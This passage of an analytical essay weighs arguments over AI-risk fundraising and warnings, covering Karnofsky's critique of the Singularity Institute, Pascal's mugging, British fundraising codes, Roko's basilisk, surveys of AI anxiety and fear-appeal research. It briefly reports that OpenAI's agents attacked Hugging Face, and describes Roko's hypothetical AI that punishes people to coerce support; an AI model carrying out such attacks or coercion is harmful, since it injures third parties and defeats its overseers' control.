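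The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, about $250,000 of it from Thiel. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would lead to substantially more activity, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it, although a project to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. He concluded that they were not yet asking GiveWell to recommend them to new donors. By January 2012, as he noted under the 2010 post, the institute's representatives had said they could use more money, but they had not explained to him how they would use it.

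### Karnofsky's case against the institute

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a 2012 LessWrong post, Karnofsky went further and argued that the institute's work might increase the danger. He imagined that its researchers had written down what they took to be safe goals for a very powerful AI, had a hundred of the world's best experts check the safety proof, and switched the machine on. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

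Karnofsky preferred what he called "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked as a tool, that powerful AI probably could too, and that the institute had hardly considered this possibility. His remaining objection was that the institute's whole picture of the future was too specific. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant.

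He also said he would hesitate to fund the institute even if he shared its mission. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. Its staff seemed to spend more time on essays and courses about rational thinking than on AI. He advised donors who cared about the cause to put their money in a fund for later use, since he thought withholding it would help the institute's mission more than giving it would.

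Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or that the institute had never clearly answered them in writing. In his reply, he argued that it was easier to reform an organisation that already had donors, staff and experience than to start another. He thought tools were less safe than they looked and that people would need the same kind of expert to check them. He also argued that agents would be more powerful than tools, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

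The two men differed most over what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser addressed people who already thought that preventing extinction was the most important use of their money, and told them that very few organisations worked on AI risk. Karnofsky compared the institute with every organisation that asks for donations. He added that the vaguer a charity's mission, the more impressive its people need to be, because donors have fewer results to judge it by. That seems right. Donors have reason to look closely at a group if few others work on the same problem, but the lack of alternatives is not evidence that its work succeeds.

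Muehlhauser has turned out to be closer to the truth about tools and agents. AI companies now build agents because customers want them, and agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Karnofsky had changed his mind well before that. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he announced that the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, planned to make AI risk a major priority. Four months later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, perhaps including the difference between tools and agents, but stopped believing this as he got to know the field.

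None of this shows that donors should have funded the institute in 2012. Companies built today's systems by training them on huge amounts of data, without first writing down a set of proven goals. So Karnofsky's prediction that the early theory would be irrelevant has held up rather well. The institute, now called MIRI, has itself largely moved from technical research to warning the public.

### The burden of proof and the expected-value reply

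When Yudkowsky grew impatient with XiXiDu in 2010, another member told him that anyone who asks people for money must justify the request at several levels of detail and be ready to repeat himself. The charity already has the information, while each donor would have to spend weeks gathering it. Donors also need some protection against fraud and wishful thinking, because most claims to have found the best use of their money are false.

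Yudkowsky answered that uncertainty lowers the value of a donation but is no reason to refuse one. Suppose one charity certainly saves a life for every $5,000, and another would save a life for every $200 if its claims were true. A donor who gives those claims a 10 per cent chance should expect the second charity to save a life for every $2,000, and so prefer it. The first charity is the better choice only if that chance is below 4 per cent. By this reasoning the donor should also give everything to the preferred charity, because a small gift does not change which charity makes better use of the next dollar. A commenter on *Should I believe what the SIAI claims* argued more generally that nobody can have solid experimental evidence about the far future, so people who insist on such evidence will ignore questions about the future even if those are by far the most important.

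The arithmetic is correct and does not conflict with the burden of proof. A donor still needs a probability to follow Yudkowsky's rule, and the charity is in the best position to give the reasons for one, which XiXiDu had asked for.

The rule is riskier when a charity could do harm. In the example, the donor can at worst waste the money. One reader of GiveWell's 2010 post asked what would happen if a charity caused the end of life by trying to prevent it. Another replied that donors do not need to be confident, as long as they expect the work to lower the risk on balance. But if a donor thinks the work is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, the expected benefit is zero, however much is at stake. Karnofsky's argument about tools and agents was a reason to fear that a charity could raise the risk it was trying to lower.

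When a commenter in the 2012 debate said that the institute's claims were extraordinary and needed extraordinary evidence, Yudkowsky also objected, saying that people confuse large consequences with low probability. Global warming has enormous consequences, but it follows from ordinary physics, so nobody needs unusual evidence to believe in it. The commenter answered that he had meant the claim that one particular charity turns money into safety better than all the others, which is improbable because it is false of nearly every charity. Yudkowsky's point is a good defence of the claim that the risk is real, but the commenter gave a good reason to doubt a claim about who can reduce it.

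GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) contains a more mathematical objection, which it illustrates with beer ratings. BeerAdvocate, a website where drinkers rate beers out of five, includes ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, in each beer's score. One five-star review therefore raises a new beer's score only to 3.78, while a hundred raise it to 4.88. Karnofsky thought donors should treat claims about charities in the same way, starting from what good works usually achieve and moving away from it only as far as the quality of the evidence allows.

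Suppose that the value of ordinary good works follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that somebody estimates the value of a donation at 10. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of *s*, the donor should expect a value of

10 / (1 + *s*²).

For an estimate of 10, an error of 0.5 gives an answer of 8, an error of 1 gives 5, an error of 3 gives 1, and an error of 10 gives about 0.1. A donor who halved the estimate to be cautious would still be relying far too much on a very rough guess.

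Yudkowsky replied that if an estimate lies ten standard deviations from what experience suggests, either the estimate or the picture of experience must be wrong, and a compromise between them hides the mistake. He was right about the example. The assumption of a bell curve also matters, because a donor should discount a very high estimate much less if a few charities really are thousands of times better than average. Neither point changes the general lesson that a rough estimate should move a donor less than a solid one with the same midpoint.

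### Pascal's mugging

Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that they did not need to show its work was likely to succeed, because even a tiny chance was worth paying for with all of humanity at stake. He called this a Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a problem that recalls Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God's existence because the reward would be infinite. The EA Forum entry on Yudkowsky's story describes a stranger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim gives him five dollars.

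The victim does not believe him but cannot rule the threat out. If the chance that he means it is one in a trillion and he threatens a trillion people, the expected loss is one life, which is worth more than five dollars. If the victim thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can threaten more people. This always works unless the victim's probability falls at least as fast as the number of people rises. A charity that argued this way could justify any request by describing a worse disaster.

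GiveWell's formula gives one reason to refuse the mugger. If someone claims a value of *X* and the error in the claim is as large as the claim itself, the expected value is *X*/(1 + *X*²), which shrinks as *X* grows beyond 1. For a claim of 10 it is about 0.1, and for a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. The victim should therefore pay less as the mugger's threat gets bigger. This result also depends on the bell curve, so it illustrates how someone could sensibly refuse but doesn't prove that they must.

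In the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead warned against calling every small probability a mugging. In some American states, a single vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting is not foolish. A donation with a 1 in 10 million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lower it by one in a billion on average. With about 7 billion people alive, that amounts to seven lives. Beckstead acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because millions of other people vote and few gave to prevent extinction.

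Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities as such. He would pay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He used "mugging" for cases in which he had no idea of the probability except that it seemed very low. Beckstead thought that people could usually give a lower bound, such as one in a million, even when they could not give a specific probability. Karnofsky said that he could not do so for the institute's chance of success.

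He also complained that most arguments for giving to prevent extinction didn't seem to depend on the facts about the world, the proposal or the people carrying it out. This is a useful test for donors, because an argument that applies equally to every organisation gives them no reason to choose the one asking for money.

The institute rejected the argument from tiny chances. Its staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they did not use it, though others might on their behalf, and Yudkowsky said that anyone who could not argue for at least a medium probability of a large impact should not bother. He thought the danger from AI was large and that people could do something about it. Pascal's mugging is therefore a fair objection to the arguments of some of the institute's supporters but not to its own. The objection applies even less to the risk itself, since the median researcher in the AI Impacts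 surveys put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent or more. The probability that a particular donation will make a difference is still small and uncertain.

### The rules for ordinary charities

British charities that use fear to raise money have to follow published rules. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code for advertisements outside television and radio, and the Advertising Standards Authority rules on complaints. Under rule 4.2 of the CAP code, advertisements "must not cause fear or distress without justifiable reason". Even justified fear must not be excessive, and advertisers must not use a shocking claim or image just to attract attention. CAP's *Fear and distress* adds that an appeal to fear may be justifiable if it encourages prudent behaviour or discourages dangerous behaviour.

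The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) has applied to all charitable institutions in the United Kingdom since 1 November 2025. The accountancy firm BHP (2025) explains that charities must be able to support their fundraising claims with evidence and must not mislead donors. They also must not put undue pressure on people. Higgs LLP's *What trustees need to know about the new Code of Fundraising Practice* adds that they must take all reasonable steps to ensure that their fundraising reflects well on themselves and other charities. The code is not legally binding (Curtis, *Code of fundraising practice 2025*, 2025), but charities that register with the regulator commit themselves to it.

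Good intentions do not exempt a charity from advertising rules. In 2003 the children's charity Barnardo's published newspaper advertisements about child poverty, one of which showed a newborn baby with a cockroach in its mouth. Hundreds of people complained, and the Advertising Standards Authority ruled against the charity, mainly because the pictures were offensive. A government campaign on climate change that began in 2009 is a closer parallel to AI risk, although no charity was involved. In 2010 the authority rejected complaints that a television advertisement from the campaign would frighten children, but it ruled against two press advertisements because they predicted extreme weather more confidently than the science supported.

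MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, is a good case to apply these rules to, though MIRI is American and the British codes do not bind it. MIRI asked for $6 million and said it had turned from technical research to raising the alarm about a race that was leading humanity to disaster. It presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a central part of that work.

The appeal would probably meet the requirement for a justifiable reason, because MIRI's staff believe what they say and want governments to act on it, and are not using a shocking claim merely to attract attention. The book's title is harder to defend as a statement of fact. Few surveyed experts would put the chance that "everyone dies" near 100 per cent, and the 2010 ruling suggests that MIRI should present the claim as its authors' judgement. Strong sales are evidence that MIRI can reach readers, but not that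 those readers have made anyone safer. In a careful appeal, MIRI would acknowledge this and explain what it could do with $6 million that it could not do with $3 million.

### Companies accused of profiting from fear

Critics accuse AI companies of benefiting from alarm, though the companies do not ask the public for donations. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, which may attract investors. The company may also win regulations that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, a form of regulatory capture.

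In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI systems, Clark wrote, find real creatures that nobody fully understands. He said he was both optimistic about the technology and deeply afraid, and he wanted the public to press AI companies to share more of what they know. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

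Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53, the Californian safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to shut out small rivals, because the law's main burdens fall on Anthropic and companies of its size. It is a weaker answer to the broader suspicion that Anthropic's position on safety benefits its business. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little when a law requires competitors to do the same, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff.

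Sacks, a technology investor, had interests of his own, as do most people who argue about AI regulation. Someone's motive is a reason to trust their word less, but it doesn't affect evidence that others can check. Clark may be right that AI systems are poorly understood even if Anthropic profits from his saying so. Whether Anthropic reduces the danger and whether the laws it favours would help are separate questions. Outsiders can reasonably give more weight to claims that go against a company's interests and to claims that independent people have examined. The METR and Redwood investigators provided such a check when they studied the attack on Hugging Face, though they relied on records that OpenAI gave them.

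## Whether distress is a reason to stay silent or to stop thinking

A woman who finds a lump in her breast must decide whether to have it examined, whether to accept the diagnosis and whether to tell her elderly mother. If her mother has a weak heart, that is a reason not to tell her, but it would be a strange reason to skip the biopsy. It is just as easy to confuse investigating AI risk with believing in it or telling others about it.

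A reason not to believe a claim need not be a reason not to investigate it or tell others about it. Weak evidence that AI will kill everyone is a reason not to believe it, but also a reason to look for better evidence. Similarly, a man with two jobs and a sick child has good reason not to study the question, but that has no bearing on what a researcher should publish. Distress is not a reason to disbelieve a claim, because how upsetting a claim is has nothing to do with whether it is true. Distress can be a reason not to investigate, and more plausibly a reason not to tell others.

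The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) points out in *Information Hazards* that even thinking about a danger may do harm, because people who have a good idea are tempted to share it. He likes to believe that research into such dangers reduces them on balance, but anyone who studies something they must not talk about will need some self-control.

### The argument from distress

Someone who wants to spare people a warning might argue as follows:

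1. The message will make the hearer suffer.
2. The hearer can do nothing useful with it.
3. No duty to inform the hearer outweighs the suffering.
4. So the speaker should withhold it.

Bostrom describes a case in which avoiding distress is a strong reason to withhold news. A mother is dying, and her only son has died in a distant war. She will die in peace if the letter with the news is delayed, but will spend her last days in despair if it comes quickly. Even here he sees reasons to tell her. She might want to change her will, and people may trust one another less if they expect others to hide bad news. On some moral theories, a life also goes worse if the person is ignorant of what matters most in it, however pleasant it feels. Still, most people would probably forgive whoever held back the letter.

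The case depends on the mother having little time left and no other way of hearing the news. When people will learn of a misfortune eventually, silence only delays their disappointment. Nearly all adults who followed the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, must have heard the claim that AI might kill everyone.

A small change to the formula for when to warn shows how much work the second premise does. The original threshold, *C*/(*B* + *C*), counts fear only as a cost of false alarms, but true warnings frighten people too. Let *B* remain the good that a true warning does, let *D* be the distress that the message causes in either case, and let *C* cover only the other costs of a false alarm. Warning is then worthwhile when

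*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 99 and *C* is 1, a *D* of 1 raises the threshold from 1 to 2 per cent. If *D* is larger than *B*, the threshold is above 100 per cent, so even certainty would not justify telling. The dying mother is in that position, at least if knowing the truth has no value in itself, but most people who hear about AI are not.

A father might ask a friend in the AI industry whether his daughter will live to grow old. The answer may well upset him. He cannot prevent a catastrophe by himself, but he can vote, write to his representative and decide how much of the next ten years to spend at work. The third premise fails because he asked. If the friend changes the subject, the father will either be falsely reassured or take the evasion as bad news, and he won't hear anything that might put his fear in proportion, such as how widely researchers' estimates differ.

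The case for silence is much stronger with an eight-year-old who has not asked, since she can do nothing about the risk and her knowing about it won't affect whether adults protect her. But if another child has told her that robots are going to kill everyone, silence leaves her alone with that claim. The adult then has to find an honest way to talk about it, as Nancy Lebovitz tried to do for children frightened by the death of the Sun.

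A legislator may be as upset as the father, but she can hold hearings and change the law. She also took a job in which other people's safety depends on what she knows. Anyone who withheld the warning to spare her feelings would be shifting the harm onto the people she represents.

The first premise is strongest for someone who already has an anxiety disorder. A warning that makes a calm reader uneasy for ten minutes may disrupt an anxious reader's sleep for a week, and a relative who knows this and brings up extinction at dinner is being needlessly unkind. But relatives should be slow to decide what an anxious person can bear. Some anxious people would rather have a clear estimate than a vague dread, and relatives can find out by asking.

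A relative at dinner can choose whom to warn about AI risk, but a writer can't choose who reads a book or newspaper article. Parents, legislators and anxious people all read it, so withholding it to protect the most fragile readers also keeps it from those who could use it. The argument from distress is therefore a good guide to private conversation but not to publishing.

### Declining to think about a danger

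Trying not to think a frightening thought is awkward because people have to know roughly what the thought is to avoid it. They may still feel the dread, having avoided only the details.

People who argue that distress is not a reason to stay silent or to stop thinking usually cite the American philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin. In *Focusing* (1978), he wrote that what is true is already so and that owning up to it doesn't make it worse. The passage, which LessWrong members call the Litany of Gendlin, ends, "People can stand what is true, for they are already enduring it."

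Gendlin is right that a danger does not shrink when people ignore it. His claim that people can stand the truth because they are already enduring it fits AI risk less well. A man who refuses to admit that his marriage is failing is already living in it, but nobody is yet enduring a catastrophe that may happen in 2040, and admitting that it may happen can make the years before it worse. So Gendlin gives people a reason to think about the risk, but he does not show that doing so is painless.

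Avoidance also distorts later judgement. Suppose there are five good arguments that AI is dangerous and five that it is not, and a reader stops reading anything frightening after the first paragraph. A year later she will know the five reassuring arguments and perhaps one of the frightening ones, and she will sincerely say that the evidence is mostly reassuring. She could correct for this if she remembered how much she had skipped, but someone who wants to forget a subject is unlikely to keep track.

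Other people may rely on her report, which matters little if she is a dentist. But if she is an engineer at an AI company who has trained herself not to wonder about worrying test results, her colleagues may treat her calm as evidence, just as XiXiDu treated the silence of well-informed people as evidence.

The best defense of looking away is that much of what feels like thinking about a danger adds no knowledge. An Arabic news article, Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, describes a mother of three in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. After reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people use image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, she thought about AI almost without pause for days. She said her mind tricks her into believing that constant thinking will somehow keep her safe. Her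 therapist helped her stop by reminding her that some things are outside her control. She had not been learning anything, so stopping did not cut an inquiry short.

Two therapists in CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) likewise distinguish being informed about AI from being consumed by it. One encourages people to research AI out of curiosity but not out of fear. That can't be quite right, since fear is often a good reason to find something out, as it is for the woman with the lump. A better test is whether another hour of reading could change an estimate or a decision.

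People also have limited attention. Nobody can investigate AI, asteroids, engineered germs and nuclear war while holding down a job, so nearly everyone has to leave most dangers to somebody else. This is a good reason for a dentist not to study AI risk, as long as some other people do. It is unrelated to distress, though, since it would apply equally to a cheerful subject.

Some people could find out but would rather not know. Doctors and judges have long argued about them.

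### What doctors may keep from patients

Doctors used to hide fatal diagnoses routinely, confident that patients were better off not knowing. When the psychiatrist Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues put similar questions to American doctors, and 97 per cent preferred to tell patients.

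The law still lets a doctor withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health, under a rule called therapeutic privilege. In Britain, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) narrowed the rule. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 per cent chance that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal birth. Her consultant did not mention this risk because serious injury to the child was much less likely, and because she thought most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. During the birth in 1999, the baby's shoulders stuck, and the delay starved him of oxygen and left him with cerebral palsy.

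British courts had mostly asked whether a responsible body of doctors would have kept quiet. The Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery, asking instead whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider the risk significant, or whether the doctor should have known that this particular patient would. The judges kept the exception for disclosures that would seriously damage a patient's health, but ruled that doctors must not use it to prevent a choice they consider unwise. They also refused to make the duty to disclose depend on the patient's questions, because patients who know little about a risk are less able to ask about it.

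The ruling helps to distinguish people's motives for restraint about AI. The AI researchers whom Carl Shulman described in 2010, who stayed silent for fear of a backlash, resemble Montgomery's consultant. They may have been right about the public, but they mainly wanted to prevent a choice, not to spare people distress. The exception does not cover ordinary upset, but someone who keeps a prediction of doom from a suicidal friend is much closer to what it allows.

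Patients may also refuse information. The judges in *Montgomery* compared this to not reading the leaflet in a packet of medicine, and the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine requires doctors to respect such wishes. The standard example is Huntington's disease, a fatal and incurable brain disease that each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting. A test has existed for decades, yet most people at risk choose not to take it. Their choice seems reasonable, but it can affect any children they have. Some fertility clinics protect the child by selecting embryos without the gene, and do not tell the parents whether either of them carries it.

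Like a patient, a citizen who prefers not to hear about AI risk can be spared the details, as long as regulators and researchers do hear them. The comparison with medicine is weaker in other ways. A doctor deals with one patient at a time, can ask how much she wants to hear, and usually knows the risk from thousands of earlier cases. People who warn the public about AI have none of these advantages. A patient can also refuse an operation, whereas nobody can opt out of the AI that other people build. This makes a warning less useful to each person who hears it, but citizens still need to know about the risk because they can accept or reject it only as voters.

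### Roko's post as a hard case

The post that Yudkowsky deleted in July 2010 drew on his own theories of how rational agents make decisions. As Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains, Roko imagined a future AI whose goal was to carry out humanity's considered wishes. To get more people to help bring it about sooner, the AI might adopt a policy of punishing anyone who had known about the dangers facing humanity and had not given all their spare income to reducing them. The threat would work best on people who had thought about it, so reading the argument supposedly put a reader at risk, hence the name "basilisk", after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko concluded that nobody should build that kind of AI, and he was not trying to raise money.

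Other members objected that the machine would gain nothing by carrying out its threat, because punishing people later cannot change what they did earlier. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and the discussion, and banned the subject. His reasons were that the post might give people nightmares, as Roko said it already had in one case, and that thinking about such blackmail in enough detail might give a future machine a motive to attempt it.

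The second reason makes the case hard. Ignoring a danger almost never reduces it, but this one, if it existed at all, mainly threatened people who thought about it. If the argument had been sound, refusing to think about it would have been a real defence.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that he had never believed Roko was right. A blackmailing machine would benefit most if people believed its threat and it didn't use resources to carry it out, and no human knows enough about such a machine to be sure that it would follow through. He had worried that a similar argument might work. Since he saw no possible benefit in reading any such argument, he thought that even a small chance of harm justified deleting the post. He added that experts should not explain in public why a dangerous idea fails, in case somebody fixes it.

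The claim that nobody could benefit is doubtful. Roko thought he was warning people against a particular design, although he could have privately told the few people working on it. The rule against explaining is worse, at least where distress is the concern. A reader lying awake over the post most needed the objections to it, and Yudkowsky had deleted those too.

Bostrom, writing a year later, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Roko's argument was almost certainly unsound and so did not qualify, though the undiscovered variants that Yudkowsky feared could have. The risk that accurate bad news will sadden people does meet the definition, and Bostrom calls it a psychological reaction hazard, but he is wary of bans. A ban can draw attention to what it suppresses, as when *Spycatcher*, a rather dull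 memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to suppress it. In many cases, he thinks, the best response to a hazard is to ignore it, and when partial information causes the harm, the remedy may be to supply the rest. He also notes that secrecy policies have often served special interests, and that people may weaken the norm of truthfulness by making convenient exceptions to it.

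The ban lasted for several years and mainly drew attention to the post. Other websites discussed it, and for a long time most people learned about it from RationalWiki, whose editors misread the argument as support for Yudkowsky's project. In 2014 the magazine Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* puts much of the blame on LessWrong's own policy, because members who had rejected the argument from the start could not say so on the site, and outsiders concluded that they believed it.

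A commenter on that post objected that people only hear about censorship that fails. According to the commenter, moderators of a technology forum on Reddit used a program to delete every post about Tesla for more than a year before anybody noticed. The objection is a good reason not to generalize from one case. But Yudkowsky's ban was different, because he announced it in capital letters to people who had already read the post.

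Even someone who thinks he was right to delete it has little reason to treat other warnings about AI the same way. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face whether or not anyone had been thinking about such attacks, and people who read about the incident can press for better safeguards.

### Evidence on anxiety about AI

Whether warnings about AI make people suffer is partly a factual question, and the evidence is thin. Surveys show growing concern, but people can be more concerned than excited about AI without suffering. Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of more than 3,400 American adults, in which 52 per cent felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. CBS News reports that the share among people aged 18 to 29 rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2026.

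Therapists describe something closer to distress. When one of them asked a workshop of psychologists in Oregon whether their clients raised existential fears about AI, about half said yes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, though each may have had only one such client or many. Boston 25 News' *Survey* reports that roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety, but the company that ran the poll sells therapy. It is also unclear how much of this anxiety is about extinction. The head of Stanford University's AI Index told reporters that most distress about AI is about more immediate concerns, and Infobae describes job loss as the most widespread fear.

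The best measurements come from a German survey of 3,270 adults in January 2025, reported in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025). Respondents rated their agreement with 21 statements from 1 to 7. The average rating was about 3.3, slightly below the midpoint of 4 (a total of 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147). People with higher scores tended to have more symptoms of general anxiety (a correlation of 0.34) and depression (0.32). Squaring these correlations shows that AI anxiety shares only about 12 per cent of its variation with general anxiety and 10 per cent with depression.

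None of the 21 statements mentions extinction. The closest are about AI getting out of control and robots becoming independent, while eight are about learning to use AI products or keeping up with them. That may be why retired people, who have no job to lose, were among the highest scorers. The sample matched the German population in age, sex and region, but it came from an online panel, and only about one in nine invitations led to a completed questionnaire.

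The German survey measured everything at the same time, so it can't show what caused what. Fear of AI may make people anxious, or anxious people may worry about AI as they do about other things. Illness or money troubles could also produce both. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, treats AI anxiety as a form of stress that can worsen existing problems. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and evidence that it causes mental illness remains limited. Jo thinks media stories and warnings from prominent experts can strengthen existential fears. This is plausible and supports the first premise of the argument from distress, but the review doesn't estimate how often it happens or how severe the effect is.

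Jo also advises clinicians to find out whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. Clinicians can hardly judge this for extinction, because experts disagree so widely about the threat. They can more reliably answer the review's other questions, about whether the patient has stopped sleeping, working or seeing friends.

There is more data on distress about climate change than on distress about AI. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who likens despair about AI to depression over the climate because in both cases people feel that something is deeply wrong and that acting would be futile. In 2021 the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried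 about climate change, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Those who thought their governments were failing to respond tended to be more distressed.

These figures suggest that a distant and disputed future can trouble very large numbers of people, but they do not show that warnings caused the distress. Some respondents had lived through floods and heatwaves, and the survey relied on respondents' own accounts of what was harming their lives. Distress may be linked to views of government because official inaction causes it, or because distressed people judge their governments more harshly. If inaction does cause distress, telling people about a danger and then doing nothing would be worse for them than telling them and acting.

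To find out how a warning affects people, researchers would have to give it to some people at random, give others something else to read, and compare how the two groups were sleeping and working weeks later. None of the surveys of AI anxiety did this.

### A request for gentler titles

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum called tcelferact opposed self-censorship in realistic appraisals of AI risk, but said that posts with titles like "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" were so hard to bear that they made the forum less inviting to use. The writer suspected that some anxious people frighten others, without meaning to, to ease their own anxiety. The writer asked authors only to avoid adding to the strain needlessly and to check that they could say what they wanted readers to do. Yudkowsky's letter to Time magazine was harrowing, but it passed this test because it called for particular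 political measures.

One commenter replied that knowing the truth matters more than how the forum feels, and that authors should put truth first when the two conflict. Little of what tcelferact had asked for conflicts with this, since the same interview under a milder title would contain the same claims. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid presentation triggers harmful mental states that a dry account of the same facts would not. The test of whether an author can name an action for readers to take is more of a problem, because researchers sometimes discover that a safety method doesn't work before anyone has a better one. They should publish that even if they have nothing to ask of the reader.

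Another commenter suggested labelling pessimistic posts so that people who felt overwhelmed could hide them. tcelferact was uneasy about letting readers filter out only the bad news, which would bias their picture of AI just as giving up on every frightening article does. Showing readers the label and letting them decide whether to open the post avoids most of that problem, since they at least know what they have skipped.

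People read a headline before they can decide whether to read the article, so even those who would rather not know about a risk may learn of it that way. That is a good reason to keep headlines calm, but not to make them vague. "An interview about whether AI could kill everyone" would frighten fewer people than "We're All Gonna Die", and it would still tell them what the interview was about.

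## What experiments show about frightening messages

Someone who watches a video called "We're All Gonna Die" might write to her representative or close the page. Psychologists have studied such responses in experiments since the 1950s, mostly using messages about smoking, disease and road accidents. They call these messages fear appeals because they try to change beliefs or behaviour by describing a threat. Few researchers have tested fear appeals about AI, so predictions about how people will respond to AI warnings have to rely on research into other dangers.

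### How a hearer responds to a threat

Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. In this model, people first judge how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). They ignore the message if they see little threat. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether an effective response exists and whether they can carry it out (efficacy).

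What they do next depends on that second judgement. People with high efficacy try to reduce the danger, while people with low efficacy try to reduce the fear instead. Witte calls these responses danger control and fear control in her later chapter *Generating Effective Risk Messages*. In an example from *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*, a driver who has been warned about phones and crashes stops texting at the wheel if he thinks he can, but may persuade himself that he texts safely if he thinks he can't. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide for people who write health messages, concludes that a frightening message can backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk.

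Suppose a nurse sees a post on her phone saying that companies are racing to build AI that could kill everyone, that some of their own staff put the chance above 10 per cent, and that it could happen before her children grow up. If she believes it, she and her family face a harm as severe as any could be, so she is frightened and looks for something to do. The post suggests nothing, and she can't think of anything herself. She can still get rid of the fear by deciding that the staff are attention seekers or by muting the account, but neither would make her safer.

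The post could include two more sentences, telling her that her parliament will soon vote on a bill requiring companies to pass independent safety tests, and that her own member is undecided and reads letters from constituents. The threat is the same, but she now has a response that might work and that she can manage after her shift. The model predicts that she is more likely to write to her member and has less need to find a reason to disbelieve the post.

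The extra sentences have to be true. One letter has a small chance of changing a vote, and a law in one country may not bind a company in another. A campaigner who has learned that fear persuades people when they believe they can act will be tempted to exaggerate how much they can achieve, which would mislead the nurse about her own influence.

A woman who sees a warning about AI might think of a film about killer robots and scroll on. In Witte's model she was never afraid, though an observer could easily mistake her reaction for denial. Giving her something to do or softening the message wouldn't help, because she needs a reason to believe that the threat is real.

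### What the pooled experiments found

In a 2000 meta-analysis, Witte and Mike Allen pooled the results of many experiments. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a later study of vaccine messages, they found that fear appeals could make people take a health threat more seriously and change their behaviour, at least if people believed they could protect themselves.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest synthesis, pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in all. It compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. For each sample, it averaged whatever measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour the experimenters had recorded, then expressed the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread.

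| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Asking for a single act | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
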